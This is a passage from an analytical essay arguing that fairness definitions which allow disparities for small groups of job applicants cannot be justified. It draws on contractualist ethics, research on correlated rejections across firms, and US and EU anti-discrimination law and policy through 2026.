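Definition 2.2 gives the same result for both systems because its draw never compares the excluded person with anyone else. The variant distinguishes them, but both still pass at δ = 0.001.

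Taurek's discussion of a rescue ship suggests why the difference matters. He imagines a volcanic island with many people at the north end, a handful in the south, and one Coast Guard ship between them. Most people think the captain has a duty to go north. Taurek accepts that the captain may have this duty, but not because more deaths are worse. If the islanders paid for the ship together, without knowing where they would be in an emergency, they could all have agreed to a policy of saving the larger number, because it gave each of them the best chance of being saved.

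He then changes the case so that most islanders live in the north and a few live permanently in the south. The southerners now know that the policy will always work against them. The policy no longer gives equal weight to their interests, and if they had enough bargaining power, they could hold out for a fairer policy, a lower price or some other benefit. Applicants facing the lottery are like the islanders who don't know where they will be, while the person whom the fixed rule always rejects is like a permanent southerner.

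Contractualists disagree about whether to judge such risks before or after the outcome. Endörfer illustrates the dispute with air travel. Ten million people live under flight paths but never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling debris, so about ten of them will be injured. If we judge the risk before the outcome, flying is permissible, because each person can complain only of a tiny risk, which is less than what travelers would lose if nobody could fly. If we judge it after the outcome, somebody can complain of a severe injury, so flying is wrong unless something makes up for that injury.

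Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging a policy by the prospects it gives each person before the outcome is known. In his best-known case, which Rüger also discusses, a virus threatens the lives of a million children, and doctors can make only one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 children will die if doctors use the second vaccine, but Frick considers it justifiable to each child because it gives each of them a better prospect than the first. If the doctors knew beforehand which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail, those children would face certain death instead of a paralyzed leg, and its use could no longer be justified to them in this way.

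The share of victims in this case is also 1 in 1,000. Frick's view could therefore justify a lottery with a small risk for everyone, but not a rule that sacrifices people we could identify beforehand. Judging after the outcome doesn't justify the rule either, since it gives the person who loses a full-strength complaint under both the lottery and the rule. Rüger argues that Frick's reasons for prioritizing identified people are unsound, and recommends an amended form of judging after the outcome. If Rüger is right, the lottery is harder to defend, but that doesn't make the fixed rule easier to defend.

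Software with fixed rates for each group is much closer to the rule than to the lottery. A member of group C may be among the lucky 10%, but can't get a better rate by waiting for another draw. If the chance of being born into C justified the disparity, almost any discrimination could be excused, because being born female or Black is also a matter of chance.

A more serious complication arises when a company has never measured how its software treats C. The company doesn't know who will lose out, so from its point of view every applicant may face a small risk. If that were enough to make the rule count as a lottery, companies could make their software easier to defend by not checking it. It makes more sense to judge the rule by what the company could find out with reasonable effort. Protected attributes, unlike the outcome of a coin toss, are often on file before the decision.

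### The same people at every company

One rejection does less harm if the applicant can go elsewhere. Suppose five companies each use software with the rates from the three-group example. The table shows the share of each group that all five reject, first if their decisions are independent within each group and then if they use identical software on identical applications.

| Rejected by all five | Independent decisions | Identical software |
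|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3% | 50% |
| Group B | 5% | 55% |
| Group C | 59% | 90% |

If the companies decide independently, a member of C is 19 times as likely as a member of A to be rejected by all of them, although the ratio at each company is only 1.8. Each company passes at ε = 0.223 and δ = 0.02. But if an auditor applies Definition 2.2 to the combined result, whether a person is shortlisted by at least one company, the tail is 3.5%, above the 2% allowed, and the companies as a group fail. If the companies use identical software, the ratio stays at 1.8, but far more people in every group are rejected by every company.

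In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) define a systemic failure as a person getting a bad result from every decision-maker. They divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if failures were independent, which is the product of the decision-makers' separate failure rates. A ratio of 1 means that systemic failure is as common as independence would predict. For the five companies with identical software, the ratio is 0.5235/0.5235⁵, or about 13.

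The effect is much larger for rare errors. If five companies each wrongly reject 1 person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, the chance that all five wrongly reject a given person is one in a million billion. If they use identical software, the chance is 1 in 1,000.

Bommasani and colleagues also have a version for groups, which depends heavily on how the groups are weighted. For the five companies with independent decisions, it gives 1.1 if each group counts in proportion to its size and 15 if only the worst-treated group counts. The size-weighted average hides what happens to C, a danger they point out.

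They then tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. On three datasets from fairness research, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed results. Outcomes were more alike when they trained only a simple classifier on top of the model than when they adjusted the model itself.

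*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), by Connor Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, examined systems already in use on 11 datasets of text, images and speech, and found that every available system misclassified some of the same people. When a system improved, the improvement mostly helped people whom another system already classified correctly, so it did little for people whom every system misclassified.

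It is harder to know how often this happens in hiring. Bommasani and colleagues note that 700 companies, including over 30% of the Fortune 100, relied on one vendor, HireVue, in 2021. But vendors may adapt their software to each client, and clients may also use other information. Human managers can share prejudices too, but the amount of bias varies between firms. Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who meets bias at one firm may therefore escape it at another, but this is less likely if both firms use the same software.

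*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes repeated rejection as a bottleneck that can keep people from many paths in life. It cites Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's argument that systemic exclusion is unfair to the people it affects even when overall accuracy is high. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that some repeated rejections are justified. Someone who hasn't passed the bar exam can't complain that every law firm turns them down. But this exception doesn't help a company that relies on the 1-in-1,000 argument, because that argument is meant to excuse discrimination.

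A limit on each company separately can't prevent every company from discriminating against the same person. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to 20 companies, and each company discriminates against one of them. If each company picks a different person, 20 people each lose one opportunity out of 20. If they all pick the same person, that person loses all 20. In both cases there are 20 wrongful rejections, and each company treats 99.9% of its applicants fairly.

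Randomization can help when several models are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose a vendor has ten such models, each of which wrongly rejects a different qualified applicant. If the vendor picks a model at random for each application, each of the ten applicants has a 10% chance of wrongful rejection at any one company and a 1 in 100,000 chance at all five companies. Randomization does not help group C if all ten models treat C badly.

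### Whether compensation settles the complaint

Molina and Loiseau say that a company might compensate the people its system discriminates against "if possible". The company would have to find them first, and a pass under Definition 2.2 doesn't show who they are.

Even if the company knows that group C is in the tail, it usually can't tell which members to compensate. At the overall rate, about 48 of the 100 would have made the shortlist instead of 10, so the company owes something to about 38 of the 90 people it rejected. If a place on the shortlist is worth $1,000, it could pay all 90 about $420 each. But more than half of them wouldn't have made the shortlist anyway, and the rest would get less than half of what they lost.

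Endörfer considers a similar choice for air travel, with the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm to falling debris. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. A scheme could pay that sum to each person who is hit, or it could pay 50 cents to each of the ten million people at risk and nothing more to the injured. Both schemes have an expected cost of $5 million. A risk-neutral person who judges before the outcome has no reason to prefer either one, yet it would be callous to tell Jeb that his 50 cents has settled the matter. Endörfer takes this as an objection to judging before the outcome.

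Defenders of that approach can say that people also have a general duty to help Jeb. Endörfer replies that if the help is worth as much as full compensation, those who judge after the outcome can permit flying too, so their view no longer looks too strict. If the help is worth much less, Jeb is still badly off when others could easily have done more for him.

The 1-in-1,000 argument is strongest when the people harmed are fully compensated, because this could make even a severe loss acceptable after the fact. But Endörfer uses Robert Nozick's demanding definition of full compensation, under which the person must end up no worse off than if the harmful act had never happened. Money may achieve this for a missed interview, but it is less likely to for years of exclusion from a profession, and it can't for someone who dies because software ranked them too low for treatment.

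Compensation also doesn't replace precautions. Rahul Kumar, whose work Endörfer discusses, would permit commercial flying only with both proper standards of care and a right to compensation. Yunmeng Cai adds that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. For group C, the precaution is to find 30 more places on the shortlist. A company that knows enough to compensate the right people usually knows enough to stop treating them worse, which makes the disparity harder to excuse.

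Finally, people may object to more than being made worse off. Kumar distinguishes objections to the consequences of allowing some kind of conduct from objections to the conduct itself. Suppose a restaurant refuses to serve members of one religion and gives each of them $100 at the door. Some of them may be better off financially, but they can still object to the policy, and the payment makes it look as though the restaurant has bought a right to discriminate. Jeb's case is different because the debris could have hit anyone under the flight path, whatever their religion.

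Payment could better justify the disparity if the people affected agreed to it beforehand, as Taurek's southerners might agree to pay less for the ship. The company would have to tell members of group C how its software treats them and let them refuse. An applicant who needs the job is in a poor position to bargain, and one who learns about the disparity only after being rejected has had no chance to bargain.

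## Exemptions for small groups in discrimination law

American hiring guidelines from 1978 excuse employers from calculating selection ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the workforce, and New York City uses the same figure for audits of hiring software. These rules exempt employers only from measuring disparities, whereas δ allows the disparity bound itself to fail for a small share of the population. Employers still may not discriminate against members of these small groups, who can still complain or sue.

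### The 2% rule for American employers

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court has read it to cover disparate impact as well. This means a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another, and that the employer can't justify by the needs of the job. The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) explain how to check for it, and the four-fifths rule comes from them. (The EEOC is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII.)

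The rule is only a screening test, so a ratio above four-fifths doesn't rule out a violation. In the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), the federal enforcement agencies deny that the rule tolerates "up to 20% discrimination". They give the example of an employer that turns away anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The ratio of the acceptance rates, 90% to 96%, is well above four-fifths, but the agencies would still find an adverse impact because Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

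The Guidelines call for caution when numbers are small. Suppose an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%). The Black rate is 75% of the white rate, but if the employer had hired one more Black applicant instead of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies wouldn't normally act on such a difference, but they might if the lower rate continued for years. They may also look at how the same procedure worked elsewhere.

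The Code of Federal Regulations' section on records, *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2000), calls for a yearly check on each group that makes up at least 2% of the local labor force or of the employer's relevant workforce. For hiring, the EEOC adds groups that make up more than 2% of applicants. In the three-group example, the company could skip the check for group C if C also made up less than 2% of the local labor force. It couldn't skip the check in the town where C makes up 30% of applicants, even though C's national share is small.

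An exemption like this makes statistical sense because a small group's selection rate can fall well below the overall rate by chance. If software shortlists half of all applicants without regard to group, and ten of the groups have 20 members each, there is a 76% chance that at least one of those ten has an observed rate below 40%, which is four-fifths of the overall rate.

But the 2% threshold is a poor test of whether a group is large enough to measure. A group that makes up 1% of 10,000 applicants has 100 members, enough to show that the software treats group C badly. A group that makes up 5% of 200 applicants has only ten members.

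The exemption also has limits. Employers with more than 100 employees must keep records for groups below 2%, though they don't have to calculate anything from them. Under the EEOC's answers, if an employer keeps no records on a religious or national-origin group, a person who complains can get the information from the employer or elsewhere, through legal process if necessary. Once that information shows an adverse impact, the Guidelines apply in full.

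Intersectional groups get a similar exemption whatever their size. Employers compare men with women and racial groups with each other, but they don't have to compare, say, Black women with white men. The EEOC reasons that neutral and objective procedures without an adverse impact on any race or sex are "unlikely" to have one on a subgroup. That may often be true of a written test, but the software that favors younger women and older men shows that it is a less safe assumption for software that can learn to combine attributes. The agencies allowed for exceptions by requiring records that identify people by both sex and race, and by treating the apparent exclusion of a subgroup as a possible sign of discrimination.

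### Audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires a bias audit of automated tools that screen people for hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use a tool only if it was audited within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. The law sets no maximum disparity, so a tool with a very large disparity can still satisfy the audit requirement.

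The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each category by dividing the category's selection rate by the highest rate. Unlike the federal Guidelines, the city requires ratios for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic men and Black women. The required audit does not cover age, disability or religion, so an older Hispanic woman is counted only as a Hispanic woman.

The DCWP added the 2% exemption late in the drafting. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lists the exemption among the changes made after comments from employers, law firms, developers and advocacy groups. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, trace it to the federal Guidelines. But the city's version uses a different base. An auditor may leave out a category with less than 2% of the audit data, whatever its share of the local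 labor force.

The exemption also covers combined categories, according to the rule's text as published by American Legal Publishing. Suppose 3% of applicants are Native American, half of them women. The auditor must report a ratio for Native Americans as a whole but can omit Native American women and Native American men, who each make up 1.5% of applicants. The rule limits the size of each omitted category but not their total. An auditor could omit six categories of 1.9% each, or 11.4% of applicants, whereas Definition 2.2 at δ = 0.02 gives small groups a combined allowance of 1%.

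According to the law firm Seyfarth, the published summary must still justify excluding a category and give that category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. In the three-group example, the summary would omit group C's ratio but report its 100 applicants and 10% selection rate. Readers could divide that rate by group A's 50% to get the ratio, 0.2. They would also know that it is based on 100 applicants, which the ratio alone wouldn't show.

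The categories most likely to fall below 2% are Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, who made up about 0.2% of the US population in the 2020 census, and Native Americans and Alaska Natives, who made up about 1.1%. Few employers publish audits, so it is hard to tell how often auditors omit these categories. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found 18 audit reports. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, since an employer can decide that its tool falls outside the law and post nothing.

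Official enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Missing audits therefore probably leave far more people uncounted than the 2% exemption does.

### *Teal* and the protection of individuals

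*Connecticut v. Teal*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1982, is the case most relevant to δ. A Connecticut agency required employees seeking permanent promotion to supervisor to pass a written test, then chose from among those who passed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Lower rate as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 68% |
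| Received a promotion | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 59% |

The test failed the four-fifths rule, but Black candidates ended up with the higher promotion rate. Four Black employees who had failed the test sued. The state argued that only the "bottom line" counted. It had some support in the Guidelines, under which agencies will usually take no action over one step if the whole process has no adverse impact. The EEOC had already explained that this was a decision about where to spend limited resources, not a rule of law.

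The Court rejected the state's defense by five votes to four. Title VII protects "any individual", and the majority held that an employer can't answer one employee's claim of discrimination by pointing to how well it treated others in the same group. Justice Powell argued in dissent that disparate impact is a claim about groups. The plaintiffs had used group statistics to show that the test was discriminatory, so in his view the state should have been able to use them to show that the whole process was not. This is a fair criticism of the Court's logic, but the test had still eliminated the four employees, regardless of who got the jobs afterwards.

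A company that relies on δ makes a weaker version of Connecticut's argument. The state could say that other members of the same group, Black employees, had gained, but the company can tell a member of group C only that it treats groups A and B well.

*Teal* doesn't settle the matter, because the Court ruled on steps in a process, not on small groups. But suppose 30,000 people take the same test, 300 of them Black, with the same pass rates. The disparity is now far too large to be chance, and the 300 have a strong claim unless the employer can justify the test. The test still satisfies Definition 2.2 at δ = 0.02, because the 300 are only 1% of the candidates. If there were only three Black candidates, they would probably lose for lack of proof, not because the law exempts groups that small.

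The case also suggests that an auditor should check the test results as well as the final promotions. At the four-fifths benchmark, Definition 2.2 gives a tail of 25% for the real test results. The tail for the promotions is 5.5%, all from white candidates' lower promotion rate. With δ = 0.1, an auditor who looked only at the promotions would pass the process even though the test results fail.

### Claims by combined groups

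Discrimination law protects individuals less well if courts won't recognize the group they belong to. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five Black women challenged the company's "last hired, first fired" layoffs. General Motors had hired no Black women at the plant before 1964, so they had the least seniority and lost their jobs in the 1970s recession. A federal district court in Missouri dismissed the sex discrimination claim, noting that the company had hired women before 1964. Those women were white. The court would not allow a claim based on race and sex combined, and it suggested that the plaintiffs take their race claim to another lawsuit against the company.

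The court feared new protected classes governed only by "the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The same growth in the number of groups led Molina and Loiseau to relax the disparity bound, but the court treated it as a reason to ignore a group that would have been easy to count.

*DeGraffenreid* is a poor guide to American law today. The appeals court upheld the result in 1977 on a different ground, that the Supreme Court had since protected most seniority systems. It declined to endorse all of the lower court's reasoning. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), another appeals court held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women fairly. Many courts have since accepted combined claims, but plaintiffs in a small combined group still have difficulty proving discrimination.

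European Union law has the same tension between individual protection and combined groups. Its equality directives define indirect discrimination as a neutral rule that would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directives set no minimum group size and have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. In *CHEZ* (2015), a case about an electricity company that hung meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the disadvantage need not be especially serious.

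A claimant doesn't always need statistics, because a court can infer the disadvantage from the rule itself, as an auditor can when software deducts points for speaking a small minority's language. Claimants from small groups who do rely on statistics face a difficulty, because the Court of Justice has told national courts to consider whether the figures cover enough people and whether they reflect mere chance.

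In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the Court of Justice rejected a discrimination claim that combined sexual orientation and age. A pension scheme paid benefits to a surviving partner only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the member turned 60. David Parris was already 64 when Ireland began to recognize civil partnerships, so as a gay man of his age he could never have qualified. The court found no discrimination on either ground, and held that the two together couldn't amount to discrimination if neither did separately.

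The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 departs from this by expressly including pay discrimination based on sex combined with another protected ground. It gave member states until June 2026 to put it into national law. It doesn't require employers to collect extra data on grounds other than sex. A Roma woman can therefore bring a combined claim about her pay, but her employer has no duty under the directive to find out how it pays Roma women.

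| Rule | What it excuses | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines | Yearly calculations for groups below 2%, and for combined groups | Larger employers' records, complaints and lawsuits |
| New York City's audit rules | Impact ratios for categories below 2% of the data | Publication of the category's numbers, and discrimination law |
| EU Pay Transparency Directive | Data on grounds other than sex | Combined claims about pay |
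| (ε, δ) fairness | Disparities of any size, for groups with a combined share of up to δ/2 | Nothing within the definition |

### American policy since 2025

The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate impact liability for groups of every size. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end this liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact liability from its rules for recipients of federal funds. The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate impact cases in 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

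The Office of Legal Counsel sets out the government's position most fully in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of June 9. The Office argues that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race. It reasons that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer who wants to avoid lawsuits has to watch the racial balance of its results. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. An employer would need to show only that its practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose, while plaintiffs would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less disparity.

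The last requirement would be hardest for small groups to meet. Members of group C might be able to show that the software shortlists few of them, but to show that another program would do better, they would need data on how that program treats people like them.

The opinion also casts doubt on the remedy, because under its reasoning even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. That could include retraining software to meet a disparity bound. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 already forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it. The city lacked the required "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A company with 20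 applicants from a group will rarely have such evidence, so correcting an unconfirmed disparity with race-conscious measures is legally risky. It is safer to look for criteria that better predict job performance.

None of this gives employers a right to discriminate against a few people. The Office of Legal Counsel itself stresses the Supreme Court's statement in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that Title VII protects every individual equally, whether in a minority or a majority. *Ames* concerned intentional discrimination, but a δ exception would be hard to reconcile with that statement.

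Title VII has not changed. Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that people can still bring their own disparate-impact suits, and Crowell & Moring note that the DOJ opinion doesn't have the force of law. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, thinks such suits matter more now that software screens so many applicants. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that the legal test for any screening device is still whether it measures what the job requires.

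The Guidelines were still in effect when the Justice Department published its opinion, but they may be rescinded. The federal government's personnel office removed its references to them on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Law360 reports in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* that by October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines for review.

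The EEOC also voted 2–1 on July 21 to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger employers break down their workforce by race and sex (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). The agency has used these reports since 1966 to set priorities and support some investigations. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that they may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Ending the reports would also affect New York City, because Local Law 144 takes its audit categories from the federal reporting requirement.

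The reports cover employees but not applicants, so a plaintiff can't use them to show how often software shortlists each group. The plaintiff needs the applicant records that employers are supposed to keep under the Guidelines. Without those records, members of a small group could still sue but might be unable to show what happened, so an exemption from measuring would have much the same effect as permission to discriminate.
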